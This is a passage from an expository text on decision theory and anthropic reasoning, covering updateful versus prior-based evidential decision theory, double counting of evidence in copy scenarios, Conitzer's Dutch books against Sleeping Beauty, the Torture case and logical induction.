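The sum on the right is the value of the bet to a lone bettor who has conditionalised on x. The factor in front of it is positive and the same for every bet, so it can't change whether the bet is worth taking. An agent that starts from the prior and counts its copies therefore bets at the odds that conditionalising would recommend, without a separate step of conditionalising. An updateful EDT agent instead calculates

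Σ P(w | x) × N × P(x | w) × g(w).

Here the reliability of the calculator enters once through P(w | x) and again through P(x | w). The odds depend on which of the two the agent includes:

| | Counts only its own bet | Counts all copies with the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps credence 0.5 in X | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Raises its credence to 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

The planning argument for conditionalisation assumed that an agent receives exactly one piece of evidence in each world. In this case every world contains copies who see "true" and copies who see "false", so the argument doesn't apply.

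Lewisian halving gives the same credence as thirding, so it does not help. It weights each world by the fraction of observers who have the agent's evidence, which is 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false. Double halving gives the right betting odds. Some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the reading rules out no world and the agent's credence in X stays at 0.5. The agent then counts the copies and bets at 99 to 1. But if N is large enough, its credence would still be 0.5 after a hundred more calculators had displayed "true", even though it would bet sensibly on X.

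### What the result depends on

If the agent cares only about its own winnings, the copies' bets don't matter to it, and it breaks even at 99 to 1. The same is true if it follows CDT, because its choice doesn't cause the copies to accept.

The number of copies matters too, but it doesn't have to be enormous. An agent that has seen "true" knows of one such reading, its own, and expects 99% of the other copies to share it if X is true and 1% if X is false. With N copies in total, the largest loss it would risk to win $1 is

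$99 × (1 + 0.99(N − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(N − 1)).

This is $99 for a single agent, about $195 for two and $4,950 for 101. Twelve copies are enough to make the original $1,000 bet look attractive.

Christiano assumes that copies with the same reading are certain to choose alike, but a weaker correlation can have nearly the same effect. Suppose accepting the bet raises each such copy's probability of accepting by only one percentage point. If there are billions of copies, their bets still matter far more than the agent's own, and the break-even odds remain close to 9,801 to 1. The odds would return to 99 to 1 only if the copies' choices were independent of the agent's.

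X must also have the same truth value for every copy, which is one reason to use a mathematical statement. Suppose instead that each copy bets on its own coin toss after consulting a detector that is 99% reliable. In every world, about half the coins land heads, and about 99% of the copies who see "heads" are right. The numbers of winners and losers are therefore about the same in every world, and the agent breaks even at 99 to 1. A large universe distorts only bets on facts that the copies share, such as mathematical truths and the constants of physics.

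Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, can have the same problem as EDT. It treats an agent's choice as the output of a procedure that its copies also run. A version that conditionalised on the reading and then added up the effects on every copy would also reach 9,801 to 1.

Finally, the agent could drop the update and keep its credence at 0.5. This gives the right odds as long as it counts the copies who share its reading. If their choices are independent of its own, or it doesn't care about them, it will bet only at even odds, as though it had never seen the calculator. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly argues that an agent that stops updating to avoid counting evidence twice may give that evidence less than its full weight.

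### Updating as part of the calculation

Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't conditionalise on its observations before it calculates expected utility. In his view, conditionalisation describes something that happens within the calculation, as the first formula above illustrates. Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent that sees a blue sky. It shouldn't discard the worlds in which the sky is another colour. It should choose the act a that maximises

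E(U | an agent like me that has seen a blue sky does a),

where U is utility and the expectation uses the prior. What the observation changes is the agent's view of whose choices it is making.

Christiano argues that the usual reasons for updating are about decisions. They are based either on counting the observers who would make a given observation or on Dutch books, so they support conclusions about how an agent should bet. If "belief" means the odds at which someone would bet, then beliefs result from applying EDT and can't also be an input to it. Similarly, he thinks an EDT agent can use causation to describe good decisions without building it into the theory. Principles such as simplicity can still help to determine the prior.

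This leaves out the accuracy argument for conditionalisation, which isn't about bets. But the proof of that argument makes the same assumption as the planning argument. If a world contains copies with different readings, we have to decide whether to average or add their accuracy, as in Sleeping Beauty's case.

### A lottery ticket and a thousand copies

Finnveden devised a case that makes the combination of EDT and the self-indication assumption look worse. An agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can donate the $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, which it would then donate. Buying the ticket is worse than donating now, because the expected donation from the ticket is only $1.

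The agent can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes. Suppose it considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies with exactly its present evidence. A winning world would then contain 1,001 agents with this evidence, and a losing world only one. The self-indication assumption weights each world by that number, so, conditional on following the plan, the agent's credence that the ticket wins is

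(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The plan therefore seems to yield an expected donation of $91, and the agent prefers it to giving $10.

The charity receives $100 however many copies there are, so their number shouldn't affect the calculation, but it does so through the agent's credence. In the lottery, deciding to make copies is also evidence of having won, because most agents who would be making that decision with that evidence are copies of a winner, whereas accepting the calculator bet was no evidence about X. Double halving avoids the mistake by leaving the credence at 0.01, and CDT avoids it because making copies can't cause the ticket to win.

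*The Anthropic Trilemma* describes an earlier scheme of this kind, in which a person who exists as a computer program buys a lottery ticket and suspends the program just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the person, runs them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and then merges them. The scheme is meant to make the person expect to find that they have won, whereas Finnveden's agent wants only to help the charity and ends up giving it less.

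In the discussion of Finnveden's post, one reader blames this result on EDT's tendency to "manage the news", that is, to choose acts because they would be good signs. Another asks whether this ever happens for reasons unrelated to self-location. XOR blackmail seems to be an example. A perfect predictor sends someone a demand for money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck her house, or she will pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is safe, so EDT recommends paying, although paying does nothing to protect the house. If she had chosen a policy before any letter arrived, EDT would have recommended refusing, since the disaster is equally likely under either policy. In both cases, an agent who follows EDT makes the mistake after updating and would have avoided it by choosing from the prior.

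### Is the larger stake real?

Finnveden calls the calculator result an "accounting error", but a participant in the same discussion thinks the agent is right to take the bet. The participant compares it to a case in which one person reads the calculator alone. Someone then makes many copies of her, with probability 0.99 if the reading is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. When she sees "true", she learns that X is probably true and also that many copies will probably share in her bet, so odds of 9,801 to 1 are correct. The participant suggests that this looks like double counting only because 0.99 appears twice, and that nobody would object if the calculator's reliability and the chance of copying were different numbers.

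The reply is that the two cases have different optimal policies. Before the reading, the person who may be copied would want to commit to betting at 9,801 to 1, whereas the agent in Christiano's case would want to commit to 99 to 1. Copying is a further event that multiplies the stakes in the first case, but in the second the number of copies who see "true" reflects the calculator's reliability, which the agent has already used to reach its credence of 0.99.

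The participant also argues that the agent would make a real error only by applying the self-indication assumption after conditionalising on the reading, which would raise the odds to 99³, or 970,299, to 1. Thirding has no such extra step, because it reaches a credence of 0.99 by weighting worlds according to how many copies see "true". *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for accepting the bet on different grounds, saying that an agent should consider both how likely X is and how much its choice influences.

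Another participant distrusts intuitions about universes full of copies, since nobody has experience making decisions for billions of people at once. But a similar conflict can arise among twenty people in a room. Suppose they know that they reason alike and care only about the group's total winnings. A fair coin determines whether a bucket contains 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, or 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws one marble and looks at it privately. If everyone with a green marble agrees, they each receive $1 and each person with a red marble pays $3.

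Someone who draws a green marble has credence 0.9 that the bucket was mostly green. The group would gain $12 in that case and lose $52 in the other, so agreeing seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. Yet before the draw, the policy of agreeing was worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. Bostrom has suggested that dividing responsibility might remove this kind of conflict. Each person with a green marble would count one eighteenth of the result if 18 people have green marbles, and half if two do. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so everyone refuses. This works because it cancels the extra weight that each person's update gave to the mostly green bucket.

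### Copies who saw the opposite reading

The agent might instead keep its updated credence and count more of its copies. Those who saw "false" are in a position that mirrors its own. Suppose someone offers them the corresponding bet, which wins $1 if X is false and loses $1,000 if it is true, and that they accept if and only if the agent does. Whether or not X is true, 99% of the copies have a correct reading and win, and 1% have a wrong reading and lose. The total is

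0.99N × $1 − 0.01N × $1,000 = −$9.01N.

The agent's credence in X no longer affects the result, so updating does no harm and the agent refuses. In general, it accepts only if the possible loss is below $99. On this view, the original mistake was leaving out the copies who saw "false".

This depends on those copies being offered a bet. If a bookmaker chooses one group at random and offers nothing to the other, the agent's odds return to 9,801 to 1. Trial-and-error learning can produce the same mistake. Identical learners can learn to take bets that lose money on average if they play this game repeatedly, try out new behaviour at the same moments, and are each rewarded in proportion to the group's total winnings. When the bet pays off, 99% of them have accepted it and become more inclined to do so again, whereas when it fails, only 1% have accepted it and become less inclined.

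One participant in the discussion replies that the agent should also consider similar choices elsewhere in the universe, where agents like it are betting on other questions they knew nothing about and some have received misleading answers. If accepting is evidence that they all accept, the agent should use the odds that work best across all these cases, which are the odds it would have chosen from the prior. Finnveden grants that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying, because the agent then bets correctly only because its situation is a small part of a much larger universe. If a decision were important enough, and common enough throughout the universe, EDT might still recommend making an exception and counting the evidence twice.

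## Different evidence in symmetric positions

Briggs's proof that double halving protects an evidential decision theorist from Dutch books assumes that her choice gives her information only about choices she makes on exactly the same evidence. In the calculator bet, however, copies who saw "false" might choose in step with copies who saw "true". If Beauty's choices are linked across different evidence in this way, EDT can lead her to a certain loss under all three of the main update rules. It can also lead an agent to pay for extra bad news.

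### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes an experiment in which Beauty always wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday before waking on Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The case closely resembles Technicolor Beauty, except that Beauty wakes in a grey room instead of sleeping through the day.

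If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the world in which her room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. In each of the other three worlds, exactly one of her two awakenings is in a white room, so thirding, Lewisian halving and double halving all give each of these worlds a credence of 1/3. In two of the three, her room on the other day is black.

On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. The ticket is worth $21 to her, so she buys it. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she buys every ticket, she loses $2 in every world:

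| Monday, Tuesday | Sunday ticket | Room tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

If Beauty follows CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her. In a white room it is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses it. If she follows EDT, she notices that her reasons for buying would be just as good in a black room. Buying now is therefore evidence that she also buys there, and the expected value of buying is

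2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4.

She buys, and by the same reasoning she buys in black rooms too.

Under the prior, buying in both kinds of room has an expected value of 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3. Beauty overlooks this in the white room because she counts her black-room purchases only in the worlds where they make money. A black-room purchase loses money only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and she rules that world out when she sees a white room. As in the calculator bet, one piece of information affects the result twice. It makes her twice as confident that there are two coloured rooms as that there is only one, and she then doubles the payoff if there are two. She would risk up to $36 to win $9 on each ticket, but the policy breaks even at a possible loss of $18.

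Briggs's proof treats Beauty's winnings from the bets she makes when she has different evidence as a constant, which cancels out when she compares accepting a bet with refusing it. Those winnings are not constant if accepting in a white room changes what she expects to do in a black one.

A halver could avoid the loss by choosing a reference class that contains the white and black awakenings but not the grey ones. White followed by grey would then get twice the weight of each of the other two worlds, so her credence in it would be 1/2. The ticket would be worth −$3 to her, as it was from the prior. Conitzer objects that the only reason to leave out the grey awakenings is the bets on offer, and that her credences shouldn't depend on which bets are offered.

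### Two people who share an account

The loss can occur without forgetting. Conitzer also describes two Beauties, White and Black, who share a bank account and both want to maximise its balance. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black does, and with probability 1/2 both wake at the same time in separate rooms. They cannot communicate, and each is sure that the other reasons as she does.

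When White wakes, she rules out that only Black is awake, which raises her credence that both are awake from 1/2 to 2/3. If she can buy the $24 ticket, which now pays $33 if both are awake, she again values buying at +$4, because she expects Black to buy one too. Between these tickets and the Sunday ticket, of which each buys half, the account loses $2 whoever wakes up.

White knows who she is and what day it is, so the rival rules for self-locating evidence give the same result here. She has only conditionalised on an ordinary fact about who is awake.

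The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than his customers. In the original case he can sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule, as Hitchcock's bookmaker did, and in this one two bookmakers with a joint account can each accompany one customer. Customers who follow EDT will still buy even if they know the whole betting strategy in advance. Conitzer is less confident that a certain loss shows irrationality when two people share it, because rational players can both do badly in a prisoner's dilemma. But White and Black have the same goal, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

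### Is one choice evidence about the other?

An evidential decision theorist might deny that Beauty's buying in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer grants that some background information would support this, such as a neurological examination showing that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But the examination might equally have shown that the colour of the room has no influence on how she decides. It would then be unreasonable to treat the choices as independent, and the argument against EDT needs only one possible case in which they are linked.

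He also thinks they should count as linked when Beauty has no special information. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. Beauty knows of no relevant difference between white and black.

The link need not be perfect. Suppose that buying in a white room raises the probability that she buys in a black one by q. Buying is then worth

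2/3 × ($9 + q × $9) − 1/3 × $24 = $6q − $2,

which is positive whenever q is above 1/3. With a weaker link she would refuse this ticket, but the bookmaker could offer better terms. She will risk up to $18 × (1 + q) to win $9, so for any positive q there are tickets that she accepts and that lose money on average from the prior.

### Where ignoring the other choice helps

CDT avoids the loss because it ignores the purchase in the other room. This works well in what *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she learns later, and each act contributes separately to the total payoff.

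Let P(v) be the prior probability of the world that contains awakening v, and let π(v, a) be what act a contributes to the payoff there. If she does a(I) whenever her evidence is I, her expected payoff from the prior, apart from a constant, is

Σ over I of [ Σ over v in I of P(v) × π(v, a(I)) ].

As in the original Sleeping Beauty bets, a thirder who follows CDT chooses the act that maximises the inner sum. No inner sum depends on what she does with other evidence, so these separate choices together form the best policy. The proof allows any number of colours, so it covers the white and black rooms.

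Outside additive games, CDT can do worse than EDT. In another of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes three times with identical evidence and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is certain that she presses the same button on the other two occasions. Whichever button that is, pressing Right now adds $100, so CDT recommends Right every time, and she receives $100. EDT recommends Left, which earns her $200.

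Conitzer varies the game to warn against inferring credences from winnings. With probability 0.01, a different game replaces the original, and Beauty earns $100 for each press of Left. If she is a causal decision theorist and knows this probability, she still presses Right, and her expected payoff is $99. If she mistakenly believed that the probability was 0.99, she would press Left, and her expected payoff would be $201. The higher payoff is no reason to think her belief correct. The same caution applies to anyone who adopts double halving because it leads EDT to bet well.

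### The prisoner and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein's Torture case has no bookmaker. Captors privately toss a fair coin to decide whether to release their prisoner, John (heads), or torture him (tails). Before telling him the result, they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. After a red light, John can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory after the first round. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

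The coin has already landed, so paying can't help John. But if he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident of tails. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged. The first light might then have been green, in which case the evidence from the two lights cancels out and the probability of tails is only 0.5. Unless John is certain that this is the first round, his credence in tails is therefore lower conditional on paying. Thirding and Lewisian halving both put it at about 0.867. According to EDT, he should pay if he cares much more about avoiding torture than about money.

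Double halving removes the incentive. Under this rule, the red light excludes only the worlds in which both lights are green. The probability of at least one red light is 0.99 if the coin landed tails and 0.19 if it landed heads. Paying can't change either number, because he can pay only after a red light has already appeared. His credence in tails is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.19) = 0.84

whether or not he pays, and he keeps his dollar.

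Isaacs and Levinstein restore the incentive by varying the brightness of the lights. A second fair coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. Now John never has the same evidence twice, so the three update rules agree. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he never pays, the dim light had a 0.9 chance of being red given tails and a 0.1 chance given heads, whichever round it appears in.

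If he pays after any red light, those chances still apply when the dim light comes first. When it comes second, an earlier bright red light would have led him to rig it. It is then red unless both lights would have been green without any rigging, so its chance of being red is 0.99 given tails and 0.19 given heads. The dim light is equally likely to come first or second, so he averages the two cases:

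| | Chance of a dim red light if tails | Chance of a dim red light if heads | Credence in tails on seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Pays after any red light | 0.945 | 0.145 | 0.867 |

Paying twice costs John $2 and lowers his credence in torture by about 0.033, so under EDT he should pay if he values avoiding torture at more than about $61.

This result relies on the same premise as Conitzer's bets. If John paid after dim red lights but not after bright ones, he could never have rigged the dim light he now sees, and his credence in tails would stay at 0.9. Paying now is good news only because it is evidence of what he does after a bright red light. Isaacs and Levinstein explicitly stipulate that John always makes the same choice, and they note that the case also works if he is less than certain of this. The case doesn't require memory loss either, since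 one could use twins who are sure they will make the same choice.

### Managing the news

Causal decision theorists have long accused EDT of "managing the news", which Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* as favouring acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse. David Lewis made this complaint in 1981, saying that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational".

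Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind. Isaacs and Levinstein think that he was right about EDT but chose a poor example, because functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, on the grounds that the agent's decision procedure influences the prediction. In the Torture case, functional and causal decision theory both recommend that John not pay, since neither his act nor his decision procedure influences the coin.

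To see what John's dollar buys, imagine 200 prisoners, with exactly average results. For 100 of them the coin lands tails.

| | Prisoners who suffer torture | Red lights they see | Red lights the others see | Share seen by torture victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 100 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone pays after red | 100 | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

Paying adds nine red lights to each group. These extra lights carry no information about the coin, so they bring the share closer to half. A red light becomes a less reliable sign of torture, but the same number of prisoners are tortured.

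Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that can predict your migraines and warns you the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will send you false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT wouldn't normally recommend paying the fee, because you would have just as many migraines. But if you have just received a warning, you would be glad to learn that you had paid the fee. John's payment has the same appeal, since it gives him evidence that he paid earlier.

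The case differs from those in which an EDT agent pays to avoid information that would change a later choice, because John has no better choice to protect. Unlike XOR blackmail, it also needs no exotic predictor. John only has to know that he tends to act the same way in similar circumstances.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for a theory that recommended manipulating beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that made people think all was well. EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but say their objection doesn't depend on the word. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that "managing the anthropic news" is counterintuitive, but regards it as no different in kind from XOR blackmail, where it holds that an agent who already has the letter should pay. Someone who accepts that verdict may accept John's paying too.

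### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential decision theorists often defend one-boxing by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) discusses a careful version of this argument by Ahmed and Huw Price. Ahmed and Price argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers have a higher average return than two-boxers. They conclude that one-boxing foreseeably does better, and that CDT commits its followers to the worse option.

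Isaacs and Levinstein apply the same argument to the Torture case. Prisoners who don't pay have a higher average return than prisoners who do, because they are tortured equally often and keep their money. Everyone can also see this in advance, so EDT commits its followers to the worse option. Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which an agent makes several choices over time and EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks such comparisons prove little, since for almost any two theories one can find cases that favour each.

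An evidential decision theorist could reply that we should compare occasions when prisoners see a red light. The prisoner is due for torture on 86.7% of these occasions for payers, compared with 90% for non-payers. But causal decision theorists argue similarly in Newcomb's problem when they insist on comparing only people who face the same box contents. Evidential decision theorists who reject that grouping need some other reason to group prisoners by what they have seen.

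One-boxers do better on average across everyone who enters the problem, whatever they find there. Prisoners who refuse to pay do better on the same kind of average. The argument therefore supports choosing the policy that is best under the prior. This agrees with updateful EDT in Newcomb's problem only because the agent sees nothing informative before choosing.

### Ratifiability and motives

Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting EDT to ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Suppose John has decided to pay after red lights. He can infer from this decision what he did in any earlier round, so his credence in tails is already 0.867, and he would do better to keep the dollar at the last moment. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, but refusing is.

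The restriction also blocks Conitzer's Dutch book. If Beauty supposes she has decided to buy in every white or black room, her purchases in black rooms are fixed, and buying the ticket in front of her is worth −$2.

This solution is unappealing to anyone who likes EDT for recommending one-boxing. An agent who has decided to take one box expects it to be full, and would gain another $1,000 by taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable either. Isaacs and Levinstein object that in some problems no act is ratifiable, because deciding on any act is evidence that another would be better.

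Ellery Eells gave another defence of EDT, the tickle defence. He argued that an agent can detect the beliefs and desires that incline her towards an act before she performs it. Once she knows about these, the act gives her no further evidence about anything else they are correlated with. In Newcomb's problem, this would remove the reason to one-box. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the defence doesn't help John, because only an actual payment alters the lights. John is certain that his choices match, so however well he understands his motives, paying now still implies that he paid after any earlier red light.

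### Narrower correlations

An evidential decision theorist could instead count only choices made on exactly the same evidence, as Tewolde and colleagues do when they define equilibria under EDT. Beauty then values the ticket in a white room at −$2 and refuses it. John ignores what paying after a dim light implies about paying after a bright one, and he refuses too. In the first version of the Torture case, he has the same evidence after every red light, so he still needs double halving to avoid paying.

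The restriction is hard to justify from within EDT, under which agents evaluate an act by everything it is evidence for. An agent who follows the restricted theory knows that her black-room choice will almost certainly match her white-room choice, but has to calculate as if it won't. The restriction also gives up some results that attract people to EDT. Suppose Beauty plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Under the restricted theory, she cooperates if both sit in white rooms, because she expects the twin to do the same. If the twin's room is black, she has to treat the twin's choice as fixed, so she defects. Since no two real situations are exactly alike, she would almost always reason like a causal decision theorist.

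Conitzer considers a different fallback position, in which EDT applies only when an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's decision, and not when it is evidence about similar choices. He doubts that anyone can draw this line coherently. For example, a predictor might run a copy of the agent, and the copy's choice would be both a similar choice and part of the environment.

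Even people with exactly the same evidence may choose differently. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a case with ten people in a room. If a fair coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Suppose each person with a red jacket can accept a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Somebody has a red jacket either way, so a double halver who finds herself wearing one keeps her credence in heads at 1/2. If the others' choices are independent of hers, she values the bet at 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = $2 and accepts. But her prior probability that the coin lands heads and she gets a red jacket is 0.05, while her prior probability that it lands tails and she gets one is 0.5. The policy of accepting is therefore worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to her.

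In Conitzer's case, Beauty's choice is correlated with too many others for double halving to compensate, and here it is correlated with too few.

### What the prior recommends

An agent that chooses a whole policy from the prior can take every correlation into account. Beauty's policy needs an action for white rooms and one for black rooms, and John's needs one for dim red lights and one for bright red lights. The table gives each policy's expected payoff, leaving out Beauty's Sunday ticket and the harm of torture, which has a probability of 1/2 whatever John does.

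| Buys the ticket, or pays the captors | Beauty's room tickets | John's payments |
|---|---|---|
| On neither kind of evidence | $0 | $0 |
| On one kind only | −$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| On both kinds | −$3.00 | −$1.09 |

Beauty's best plan is to buy only the Sunday ticket, which is worth $1 to her. John's best plan is never to pay. Neither has to determine how closely the two choices are linked, because acting on either kind of evidence loses money regardless of what happens with the other. They also don't need a rule for self-locating beliefs, since the calculation uses only the probabilities of the coins and the lights.

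An updateful EDT agent would agree with these plans if it could commit to one before waking or seeing a light. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* concludes that such an agent should commit when it can, and otherwise act on its updated credences. If John had no chance to commit before he saw the red light, he would still pay the dollar under this advice.

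## Learning logical and mathematical facts

The agent in the calculator bet gave a mathematical statement a credence of 0.5. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. A mathematical statement is true in every possible world or in none, so its credence has to be 1 or 0. A mathematician who has just found a proof therefore has nothing to conditionalise on.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It follows from the seemingly harmless rule that if A implies B, one's credence in B must be at least as high as one's credence in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its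 negation.

Suppose an agent obeys this requirement and then reads a proof of a theorem T. Since P(T) is 1,

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H),

so conditionalising on T leaves every credence as it was. If the agent had started with an intermediate credence in T, it would have been open to a Dutch book. Ellery Eells observed that a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the digit is not in fact a 7, an agent that pays $10 for a ticket returning $100 if it is a 7 will lose $10 in every possible world.

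In 1967 Ian Hacking traced the problem to the choice of worlds. A Dutch book guarantees a loss in every possible world, so the force of the argument depends on which worlds one counts. Hacking proposed counting the personally possible worlds, which are those the person hasn't yet ruled out, even if they contain a hidden contradiction. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends this with the example of a student halfway through the truth table for an unfamiliar formula. Someone who knew more logic could see that the formula has to be true, but she can't yet, and it would be harsh to call her irrational for being unsure.

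Suppose she has credences in three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B" in a notation she can't yet read. All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and no credences expose her to a loss in all eight. Learning to read C rules out four combinations. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A or in B, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum. The more logic she learns, the more closely her credences have to follow the usual axioms.

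Learning of this sort isn't always conditionalisation. The student may never have considered the sentence "C means A or B", and her credences in A, B and C don't settle how she should respond to learning it. Suppose all three were 0.5. If she had spread her credence evenly over the eight combinations of truth values, removing the four that the sentence rules out and rescaling the rest would raise her credence in C to 0.75. If she had divided it equally between "all true" and "all false", her credence in C would stay at 0.5. As Pettigrew points out, Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument doesn't apply to her, because it requires a prior credence in each combination. He thinks Lewis's Dutch book argument still applies.

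In 1980 Clark Glymour raised a related difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, and conditionalising on something with credence 1 can't raise the credence of anything else.

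Daniel Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* that Einstein's new evidence was the logical fact that his theory entails the shift. Suppose a physicist who is certain of the shift has credence 0.2 that the theory is true and entails the shift, 0.1 that it is true and doesn't, 0.2 that it is false and does, and 0.5 that it is false and doesn't. Conditionalising on the entailment raises her credence in the theory from 0.3 to 0.5. Other starting credences would have lowered her credence in the theory, so Garber's reply explains how a derivation could support a theory but not why it should.

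Hacking and Garber both add possibilities so that there is something to learn. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, instead proposes changing the update rule. Under the new rule, two pieces of evidence that are true in exactly the same worlds can justify different changes of credence if different facts make them true.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for how unsure an agent should be about mathematics, the logical induction criterion, which they explain by analogy with a stock market. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the agent's credence in the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable program lists theorems one after another.

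Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can exploit it. This condition is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, because someone who happens to know a digit of π can still take a little of the agent's money. But no efficient method can keep taking it for ever.

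Suppose a program takes years to run and always returns 0, 1 or 2. For some input, the agent prices shares in the three possible results at $0.50, $0.40 and $0.30. A trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.20 and will owe $1 on exactly one of them, so the trader makes $0.20 whatever the result. If the agent kept making errors of this size on new inputs, the trader's profits would have no limit. To prevent this, the three prices must come ever closer to a total of $1, even for inputs on which nobody has run the program.

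*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic, a trader can use it to make money until the prices reflect the pattern. Where no efficient method can find a pattern, the agent relies on frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the agent's credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

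Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion. Their procedure combines more and more traders into one, and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader would make no trades.

A logical inductor doesn't update its credences from one day to the next by conditionalising. It need not preserve the ratios between its credences in the possibilities that a new theorem leaves open. It can also recover from unjustified certainty. One could set all its credences to 0 on the 23rd day and it would still meet the logical induction criterion, whereas an agent that conditionalises can never raise a credence of 0. Its credences need to satisfy the probability axioms only in the limit. On a particular day, its credence in "A and B" might be 0.12 while its credence in B is 0.01. The ratio formula would then give a credence of 12 in A given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues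 cap conditional credences at 1.

Conditioning each day's prices of a logical inductor on some sentence still produces a logical inductor, now for a system with that sentence as an extra axiom. One could even start without any axioms for arithmetic and condition on them, because the inductor's limiting prices give some probability to any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate. This doesn't work with Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for predicting sequences, which gives some probability to every computable sequence. The probability it gives to the axioms of arithmetic taken together shrinks towards zero as one adds more of them, so the conditional probabilities may stop making sense.

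The criterion allows any finite number of bad days, so it guarantees nothing about an agent's credence on the day the agent has to bet. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their procedure as too inefficient to use, and it provides no method for choosing acts or deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

### Superconditioning

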